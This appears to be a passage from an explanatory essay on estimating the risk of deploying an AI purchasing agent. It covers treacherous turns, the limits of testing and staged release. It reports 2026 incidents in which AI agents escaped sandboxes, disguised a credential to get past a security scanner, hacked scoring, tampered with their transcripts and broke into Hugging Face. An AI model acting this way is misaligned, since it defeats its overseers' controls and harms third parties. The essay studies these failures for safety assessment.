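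Yudkowsky separates these two cases by asking how good the programmers and the AI each expect the outcome to be, by human values, compared with never running the AI.

| | Programmers' expectation during development | AI's expectation during development | AI's expectation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider choice of actions | Good | Good | Bad |
| Treacherous turn | Good | Bad | Bad |

When a failure comes from a wider choice of actions, the AI can pass the earlier tests without deceiving anyone, and would give an honest, reassuring answer if asked about its plans. In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows something during the tests that its programmers don't. A reliable way of reading its reasoning could therefore reveal a treacherous turn in advance, but might not reveal a harmful choice that the AI hasn't yet considered.

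Finally, some part of the system may behave differently under heavier use, which Yudkowsky calls "revving into the red". In one of his examples, an AI that weighs actions by their possible effects might act sensibly while it considers only ordinary possibilities. With more computing power, it might start to consider very improbable possibilities with enormous effects, which would then dominate its decisions. A more ordinary failure would be for the purchasing agent to follow the company's rules through fifty messages but lose track of them after five thousand.

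All three are arguments about what could happen, and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often it would. The treacherous turn has the most preconditions, since the AI needs a lasting aim of its own, an understanding of its developers and the ability to conceal what it wants. Developers have mostly trained models on tasks that last about a week at most, which may teach a model to seek quick rewards instead of planning years ahead. A wider choice of actions can lead to failure without any of these preconditions, so the purchasing company has more reason to worry about that than about a treacherous turn.

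### Good behaviour as evidence

The likelihood ratio of a test result is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. If a sound agent would certainly pass a trial and a faulty one would pass half the time, a pass doubles the odds that the agent is sound. If both would certainly pass, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

Suppose the lead considers three possibilities before the trials.

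| | Before the trials | Chance of passing them all | After passing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is sound | 80% | 100% | 88.4% |
| It has a fault that the trials can reveal | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| It has a fault that appears only in real use | 10% | 100% | 11.0% |

The trials were worth running because they nearly ruled out the ordinary faults. But a late-appearing fault is now slightly more probable than before, since it is one of the two remaining explanations for a perfect record. However many trials the team adds, the chance that the agent is sound can't rise above 0.80/0.90, or 89%.

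This limit depends on the 100% in the last row. Suppose instead that a faulty agent tried to hide its fault but revealed it on one order in 1,000, independently each time. It would get through 9,000 orders undetected only about once in 8,000 attempts, so a clean record would be excellent evidence against such a fault. Long testing is much less useful if the agent's slips depend on whether it recognises the trial (evaluation awareness), because then it may make none during the trial.

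A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of a hidden fault unchanged. A project lead who put it at 1% before the trials should still put it at about 1% afterwards, and anyone who puts it at 50% needs an argument for that figure. The possibility of a treacherous turn only explains why good behaviour in the trials hasn't lowered the estimate.

### The safety-test objection

Bostrom argues that an unfriendly AI would behave well in safety tests, because good behaviour would get it released. He is answering many people's first reply to warnings about dangerous AI, which is that engineers should test a system somewhere safe and release it only if it behaves well. Arbital calls this the safety test objection and takes it from the legal scholar John Danaher. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* describes a simulated environment, or "box", in which engineers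 would repeat realistic trials until they were satisfied that the AI was benevolent.

Danaher worries about where this answer leads, and compares it with sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. Many atheists conclude that it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to conclude this, because God may have reasons beyond human understanding. According to Danaher, Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer what an AI is like from how it seems, because it could outwit us.

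If so, no amount of testing could show that an AI was safe. Danaher thinks this could either show that the position is absurd or give people another reason to share Bostrom's fears. He grants that Bostrom might accept some level of evidence, but finds little sign in the book that he would. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn as an objection to several proposals for controlling AI, and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

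Yudkowsky accepts part of this. Suppose someone promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. You can't reassure yourself by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because an altruist and a con man would both hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky concludes that short-term outward behaviour can't be strong evidence about the long-term behaviour of a mind that plans strategically.

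But he thinks some things could be evidence that an AI is honest. Developers could monitor an AI's reasoning and record it permanently, so that they would catch its first intention to hide something before it had learned how to hide that intention. He compares this to an investor who deals only with entrepreneurs who have worn a thought recorder since birth. He also rejects the comparison with theism, because expecting a con man to have a warm handshake takes no special pleading, while the explanations for why a benevolent God would create malaria are strained.

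This answers Danaher's objection that no evidence could count. It doesn't show that the necessary evidence is available, since the records would have to be complete and the AI's written reasoning would have to reflect what actually drives its behaviour. The con man is also an extreme case, because he knows exactly what his victim wants to see and never slips. An AI with poorer judgement might reveal its deception in ordinary trials.

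### Whether there is one decisive first try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) go further, arguing that once an AI can kill everyone, a failure leaves nobody to learn from it. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods then have to work the first time on one that differs in ways they couldn't test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

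In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano had answered an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend, has to succeed on the first critical try. But he thought researchers would learn a lot before then from experiments and failures with weaker systems, as in other kinds of engineering.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks whether a first critical try has to happen at all. He ties it to the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He thinks society could plausibly keep any single AI from ever being in that position, and that this is worth working towards. He expects it to be harder to keep many AIs from being able to disempower humanity together.

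Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how closely the early failures will resemble the later ones. But someone could agree with Christiano that developers will learn a great deal from practice on weaker systems and still be nearly as worried as Yudkowsky, because developers must remove every fatal fault. Suppose a powerful AI could have ten separate fatal faults, and practice gives developers a 95% chance of removing each one. The chance that they remove all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a 99% chance for each, it would be about 90%.

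The purchasing company, by contrast, can learn from real use, so long as the first failure isn't ruinous and somebody notices it. A loss of $100,000 would count as a failure in the lead's estimate, but the company would survive it and could change the agent afterwards.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, developers reported failures that they had missed when testing models before use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff limited, monitored access, saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations hadn't captured, and paused the model's use.

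In one case, OpenAI had asked the model to improve a method for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's public instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model followed those instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, so they had behaved well partly because they were less persistent.

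In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past. It openly described what it was doing, both to the user and in its reasoning. This was a clear breach but not a treacherous turn, because the model did not try to deceive the user.

OpenAI attributes the gap in its tests to evaluations that suited models working for shorter periods. Its controls also approved or blocked one action at a time, but over hours or days, a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would have approved. The model also got worse at remembering instructions the longer it worked, which is an ordinary example of a part failing under heavier use.

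OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews each whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But the replays were few and all came from failures the company already knew about. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

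### The Hugging Face incident

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI connected its own agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking a difficult cybersecurity test under reduced safeguards. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They found ways around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's.

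OpenAI also invited outside investigators. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They had misunderstood OpenAI's scoring, which didn't include the check they spent days trying to defeat.

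METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, and they didn't check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, though METR says its account notes any omission important to its conclusions.

The intrusion came late, but the behaviour behind it didn't.

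| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for others during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents using a message board |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, then blocks a known route and rebuilds the affected service |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
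| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after the June alert, the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They repaired the damage they could see, and within days the agents found another way to do the same thing.

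Both sides of the dispute over the first try can find support here. Informative failures occurred two months before the serious one, as Christiano would expect. But people have to recognise a warning and act on it, which OpenAI did not do in time, although it had the information. The agents' combined efforts also bear on Carlsmith's harder case, since METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

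OpenAI had not neglected testing before either case.

| | What OpenAI had tested or monitored | What it had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Behaviour in its existing evaluations, and individual actions during use | Persistence over long periods, and harmful sequences of steps |
| Hugging Face incident | The sandbox itself, many training runs and most internal use of coding agents | Unknown flaws in a service reachable from the sandbox, and these evaluations, on which the monitors did not run |

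OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around its public products can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results are OpenAI's own, and its investigators already knew what to look for. The setting also matters when interpreting the reassuring weeks in the July 20 post, which covered monitored use of one model by staff. The trouble occurred in evaluations without those monitors.

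The incident also weakens the case for relying on records. METR found that agents researched how to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scoring system to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had altered some parts to make it appear that they had run a different command. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale, and the investigators could still read the agents' reasoning, in which many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. That reasoning is the kind of evidence Yudkowsky asks for, but anyone who plans to rely on it has to store it where the agent can't change it.

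### A model that testing stopped

Tests before release do sometimes work. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This resembles the failures of the summer, but this time OpenAI found the problem before the public had access.

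OpenAI may have caught it partly because those earlier failures had shown what to test for. The case is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release, but weak evidence about faults in models that pass, because this model's fault was one that testing could detect. We also can't count how many harmful releases testing has prevented, because nobody sees what a cancelled model would have done.

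The 9,000 clean orders are still evidence for the lead. She should work out which faults they would have revealed, and find other evidence about the rest.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

If a fault is merely rare, a team can measure signs of it before it causes a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model's answers to the same message vary. They call the chance that a given message gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. A message with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually look harmless in a single trial, but repeated trials will show that it isn't.

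Most of the danger comes from the few worst messages, and a larger set of messages will usually include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that if one message in n has an elicitation probability above p, then −log p falls roughly as a power of n. They measure elicitation probabilities on a small set of messages, fit a line to the ten highest on suitable logarithmic scales, and extend it to larger n.

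Suppose −log p falls by a third each time the number of messages grows tenfold, and the purchasing team has tested 1,000 messages.

| Number of messages | Chance that the worst one makes the agent obey a hidden order | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 460 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In a single pass through the 1,000 messages, the agent would probably have obeyed none of them. The team could still infer from these invented figures that a serious weakness is likely to appear at a larger scale. Many small chances can also add up. If each of 10,000 messages had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time.

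Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the measurements instead of extending the line through the worst ones.

| Forecast of the worst message's probability | Extending the worst cases | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
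| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. Of the forecasts from 900 messages to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were more often too high than too low, which matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false confidence.

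Those tests mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test that used repeated answers from the model instead, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst message would succeed more than half the time. It also gave useful forecasts of whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but only in multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in a real job.

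The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assumed that test messages and real ones come from the same source, and say they didn't study cases where this is false. The assumption would fail if fraudsters changed their messages after seeing what the agent does, or if a model behaved well only while being tested. The purchasing team can use the method for hidden instructions of the kinds it has already collected, but not to forecast what happens when the agent gains new powers.

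### Tests as long as the job

The lead's 9,000 orders also differ from a real year because the team started a fresh copy of the agent for each trial, so every order was that copy's first and only one. In real use, a single agent will work for months, keep notes and build up a history with each supplier.

If the year is the proper unit, the uniform prior gives the agent a 50% chance of getting through the next year, the same as if the team had run no trials. That estimate is too low, because the single orders show that many simple faults are rare. But they give no evidence about a fault that builds up over time. If the team simulated whole years instead, eighteen without a failure would raise the agent's chance to 19/20, or 95%.

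OpenAI reached a similar view after pausing its model, and writes that tests should match the length and kind of work the model will do in real use. It found that improvement on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. The purchasing team could simulate a year of orders in a week, using one agent throughout, with suppliers who become friendlier, change their bank details or grow impatient. The agent should have the same permissions, tools and monitoring as it will have in real use. A simulation can't include a trick that nobody on the team has thought of, so even eighteen years without a failure would support an estimate of 95% only for a year much like the simulated ones.

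### Releasing the agent in stages

Starting small gives the company evidence about conditions it can't simulate. If the agent fails, it does so while it can do little damage, and the company can stop before a second failure. Expanding in stages doesn't by itself make a first failure less likely. Under the formula, the chance of going from 9,000 clean orders to 18,000 without a failure is 50% whether the company does it in one step or ten, because the chances for the ten steps multiply to the same number.

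Suppose that for the first three months an employee approves every payment and the agent can't place an order above $1,000, and that a late-appearing fault has a 60% chance of appearing in this stage without causing a serious incident. If no such fault appears in the three months, the chance that the agent has one falls from 11% to 4.7%. If half of these faults would cause a serious incident in the rest of the year, the risk of such an incident falls from 5.5% to 2.4%.

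The 60% is a guess, and for some faults it should be zero. A dishonest supplier may deliver small orders perfectly until the limit rises, then take a large payment and disappear. An agent that behaves well only because an employee is checking would also pass this stage. Each time the company raises the limit or removes a check, conditions change somewhat, so the clean record is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave next.

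Changing one thing at a time therefore helps, as does deciding beforehand what would make the company go back a stage. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its most severe alerts: staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The purchasing company could go further and keep the $1,000 limit and the employee's approval for the whole year. This would save less work, but the agent would keep operating under the conditions that produced its record.

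## Allowing for kinds of failure nobody has listed

The lead got her 95% by multiplying the chances of avoiding five failures, which gives every other kind of failure a probability of zero. She doesn't believe that, but her list is easy to mistake for a complete one because only the failures she has thought of have names and numbers. She can correct the estimate by including a catch-all, the probability that an unlisted kind of failure causes a serious incident within the year.

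An estimate needs a catch-all for unlisted failures only if it was built from a list of possible failures. The 70% base rate from the twenty comparable companies already covers failures that nobody foresaw, because the lead counted every serious incident at those companies, whatever its cause.

### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The tree in this study showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), participants imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car didn't start, and estimated how many of those delays each branch caused. Some participants saw the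 full tree, and others saw a pruned tree without three of the named branches. The instructions told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the share of the missing branches to "all other problems".

| Participants who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", pruned tree | "All other" if the whole missing share had moved |
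|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief were missing, students moved only 16% of those branches' share to "all other problems" and most of the rest to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

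The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems harsh given these figures, although the comparison is rough because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, but even they didn't adjust fully.

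A second study by the same researchers repeated the result. Participants who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. So a short list can lower the estimate of the total risk, which is what the board wants to know.

The benchmark in these experiments was estimates from other people who saw the full tree, not repair records, and those people may themselves have been wrong about how often batteries fail. But the experiments do show that people's estimates depend heavily on which causes they see.

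### Three explanations for the missing share

People might underestimate "all other problems" for reasons other than forgetting. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. Availability means that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and the words "all other problems" don't remind anyone of a faulty ignition. Ambiguity means that people think of a cause but count it under a branch that is still there, such as a corroded cable under "battery". Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, so they reasonably conclude that little is missing.

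To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was, and studied how people came up with causes separately from how they sorted them. They concluded that biased availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. Unclear categories made the problem worse. Participants had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but those ideas caused none of the underestimation.

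Warning the board that the lead's list is incomplete probably won't help much, because the main problem is availability. The instructions in the 1978 experiment already contained such a warning. A warning could have been enough if credibility had been the explanation, but the board needs either the missing causes or a number that doesn't depend on anyone remembering them.

### Past incidents outside the list

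One way to get such a number is to take earlier projects whose teams listed the risks beforehand and count how many of their incidents were of a kind not on the list. Six of the twenty comparable companies had a serious incident. Suppose all six had made lists before launching, and two of the incidents were of kinds the company hadn't listed. There was then one incident of an unlisted kind for every two of a listed kind. If the lead puts the chance of her listed failures at 5%, her catch-all is half of that, or 2.5%. If she later doubles the 5%, the catch-all doubles too.

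With only six incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share of surprises runs from 4% to 78%, which gives a catch-all anywhere from 0.2% to 17%. The company's other software projects would provide more incidents, but that work is less like purchasing.

The result also depends on how broad the entries are. A laboratory with "an agent escapes its sandbox" on its list could claim to have foreseen the intrusion at Hugging Face, although that entry wouldn't have led anyone to look for the agents' message board. A fairer rule is to count an incident as listed only if someone who didn't write the list judges that the entry was specific enough to suggest a precaution against it.

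### Kinds of failure seen only once

The team's trials provide evidence about kinds of failure it hasn't yet seen. Suppose the team has logged 60 failures, most of them minor, including those from trials before the last repair.

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | 24 |
| Wrong supplier | 15 |
| Duplicate order | 11 |
| Obeyed a hidden instruction | 7 |
| Paid in the wrong currency | 1 |
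| Delivered to a closed warehouse | 1 |
| Sent one supplier's quote to another | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, approximates the share of future failures that will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures seen, which here is 3/60, or 5%.

The reason is that if any one of the 60 failures had come last, it would have been of a new kind only if the log contained no other failure of its kind, which is true of three of them. More generally, if kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all failures, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N independent failures is N × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing by N gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last failure is of a kind that didn't appear among the earlier ones.

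The 5% is the share of failures that are of a new kind, not the chance of a serious incident. If the agent has 20 failures of any size in a year, about one will be of a new kind. If one in fifty new kinds of failure causes a serious incident, the catch-all for the year is about 2%. The one in fifty is a guess and may be too low, because the company has no control designed for a failure it has never seen.

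Three is also a small count, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The team can change the estimate just by redrawing its categories. If it had grouped the three single failures as "clerical errors", no kind would have appeared only once and the estimate would have been zero. The team should therefore settle its categories before counting.

The calculation assumes that the next failure will come from the same conditions as the failures in testing, so the estimate is too low if real use differs in ways that bring new failures. The team invented the suppliers in its trials, so some faults can't appear there. Suppose 20% of the failures in real use come from conditions missing from the trials, and half of those are of a new kind. The share of new kinds is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%, and the catch-all rises from 2% to about 5.5%. The estimate can also be too high if the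 team fills its trials with bizarre cases that real suppliers would never produce.

Repairs also raise the share of failures that are of a new kind. Out of every 100 failures, an estimated 95 are of a familiar kind and five are of a new one. If repairs prevent nine-tenths of the familiar failures, 9.5 of those remain alongside the five new ones, so new kinds now make up 34% of the total. The agent is much safer than before, but it is still just as likely to fail in a new way.

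### The chance that the argument is wrong

The lead may have listed every kind of failure and still have made a mistake somewhere else in her reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of an outcome only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the bad outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

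P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the lead uses her improved argument to estimate a 1% chance of a serious incident. She is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the chance would be 30% if it were flawed. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0245, or 2.45%, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The effect is largest when the argument gives a very low risk. The rows below keep the same 95% and 30%.

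| Risk if the argument is sound | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2.45% |
| 5% | 6.25% |
| 30% | 30% |

Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

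One way to judge how likely an argument is to be flawed is to examine its theory, its model and its calculations separately. Each has failed in well-known cases. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat loss to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years, which was far too low, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

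The lead could go through her own argument in the same way. Suppose she thinks there is a 99% chance that her general picture of how purchasing goes wrong is adequate, a 97% chance that her probabilities are adequate if that picture is, and a 99% chance that her arithmetic is correct. The probability that her argument is sound is then 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95.

Records of other people's mistakes suggest that the lead shouldn't be much more than 95% confident in her argument. Studies of hospitals imply that about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though such errors can kill. One statistical model estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. People are also poor judges of their own certainty. When participants in a study by Slovic and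 colleagues gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73% of the time. If the lead lowered her confidence in the argument from 95% to 80%, her estimate of the risk would rise from 2.45% to 6.8%.

The chance of the bad outcome given a flaw is even harder to estimate, and it is easy to leave out. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Using error rates in scientific journals as a guide, it suggests a one in 10 or one in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment is wrong. It concludes that this chance mostly determines the upper limit on the risk, but that limit assumes disaster is certain if the assessment is wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British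 Medical Journal* were flawed, but mostly because of rounding and copying errors, which often don't change a paper's conclusion.

A serious flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the project is dangerous. The safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, relied partly on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only observe a planet that had survived, however unlikely its survival had been. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

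A second argument reduces the problem if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. The case that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't create a dangerous black hole had three layers. Black holes that small should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then natural collisions would already have revealed any danger. If that were wrong too, dangerous black holes from natural collisions would have destroyed dense stars that still exist. The purchasing company could add a layer by having its banking system limit payments whatever the agent does. If the lead's argument has a 5% chance of being flawed and the limit independently has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.5%. With the other figures unchanged, the risk falls from 2.45% to about 1.1%.

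If the lead's argument leaves out a kind of failure, that is a flaw. The 1.5% that comes from a possible flaw in the argument therefore covers some of the same risk as a catch-all based on past surprises or on the trial log, so she shouldn't add it to the catch-all.

### Making the list longer

A longer list of possible failures leaves less for the catch-all to cover, and the company can take precautions only against failures it has thought of. One way to lengthen the list is a premortem, in which the team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with an ordinary critique, in which people say what might go wrong. The purchasing lead would ask her colleagues to imagine that it is a year after launch and the company has had a serious incident, and each of them would write down what happened.

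The evidence for premortems is limited, and the studies measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) | Imagining that an event has certainly happened, or that it might happen | About 30% more reasons |
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) | Ways of evaluating a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, with 178 students in five groups | Confidence fell about twice as much as after listing pros and cons, or cons alone |
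| Peabody (2017) | Premortem or standard military evaluation, with 52 army cadets in teams | Fewer fouls and less fixation in field exercises |

*The premortem*, which describes the 1989 and 2010 studies, calls the academic literature thin. The 30% figure measures the number of reasons, and some of the extra ones may be far-fetched. A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were already overconfident, and the 2010 result doesn't show whether they were. Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017) is the most useful of the three studies for the lead because it measured how well teams carried out their plans, and the premortem took them no extra time. But the exercises were short, and none of the studies followed a project for a year.

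*Problems with Premortems* (2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. For example, the purchasing team might blame a clever fraudster and leave out its own decision to let the agent change suppliers' bank details. The lead could ask everyone to name at least one cause that began with the team's own decision.

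She also shouldn't stop just because ideas have become hard to find. In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with more causes gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Finding many causes felt difficult, and they apparently took this as a sign that few were left. In later experiments, this happened mainly among people who knew less about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they had recalled.

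Prompts can help people think of ideas that they wouldn't think of unaided. Slovic and colleagues collected the ways experts overlook or misjudge paths to disaster, and each has a plausible counterpart in purchasing.

| What experts overlooked | Past case | Possible counterpart in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant misdiagnosed its problems | An employee dismisses a fraud alert without reading it |
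| Limits of current knowledge | Farmers used DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects | A kind of text that nobody has studied changes what the agent does |
| How the parts work together | A loss of pressure in the DC-10's cargo hold destroyed vital controls | Stock records update late, so the agent reorders goods that have arrived |
| Slow, cumulative effects | Researchers were slow to discover the damage from acid rain | The agent gradually moves all its orders to one supplier, which then raises its prices |
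| People's response to a safety measure | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains | Staff stop checking deliveries because the agent checks invoices |
| One cause that defeats several safeguards | A single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant | One false bank record gets past both the agent and the fraud check |

Separate teams can make the list longer still, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many kinds of failure are missing. Suppose one team lists 12 kinds, another lists 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of all kinds. Its 10 would then be half of a total of about 20. The two lists together contain 16, which leaves about four that neither team found.

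This works only if the teams write their lists before talking to each other. Even then, four is probably too low, because both teams will think of the obvious failures and miss the obscure ones. Two teams that have read the same articles about AI agents will miss even more of the same failures. The lead could invite someone from accounts, someone who handles suppliers' complaints, and a security specialist from outside the company.

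When a forecaster adds a failure to her list, she should subtract its probability from the catch-all, which is the probability she set aside for unlisted failures. If a premortem turns up a failure with a 4% chance and her catch-all was 2.5%, the catch-all was too small, and she has reason to wonder what else she has missed. A long list can also make an estimate too pessimistic. If she adds fifteen far-fetched failures and gives each a 1% chance because she doesn't like to write anything smaller, together they have a 14% chance of causing at least one incident, assuming they are independent.

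### Whether a catch-all can justify any number

Leaving out a catch-all probability for unknown failures sets it at zero, and the project lead has no evidence for zero. This is true even if, as a critic may object, nobody can check the figure, and people can therefore choose a large one to stop a project they dislike or a tiny one to get a launch they want.

Ord and colleagues answer a version of this objection, which is that if no argument is ever certain, we can't seem to rule out disaster even from dropping a pencil, so their method might forbid everything. They reply that when nobody can name a way for an action to cause a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. The purchasing company knows some ways an AI agent could do harm, so the agent's unknown risks may not cancel out completely. But employees who do the purchasing can also fail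 in ways nobody has listed, so the board should give that option a catch-all too.

The method also limits what a critic can claim. Before seeing the result, the lead can choose which incidents to count, or write down the chance that her argument is flawed and the chance of an incident if it is. If she thinks the chance of a flaw is between 2% and 20%, and the chance of an incident given a flaw is between 10% and 50%, the flaw contributes between 0.2% and 10% to the risk. That range is wide, but a critic who wants a catch-all of 50% has to defend a much higher chance of a flaw, for example that the argument is certainly flawed and that an incident is then as likely as not.

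Allowing for the possibility that an argument is flawed pulls extreme estimates toward the middle from both ends, so it doesn't always favour the pessimist. Suppose someone argues that advanced AI is 99% certain to cause a catastrophe. If the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would then be 10%, the estimate falls to 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = 81%. There is no record of past failures from which to estimate the inputs for a question like this, so people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about the catch-all as well.

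## Combining the parts into one probability

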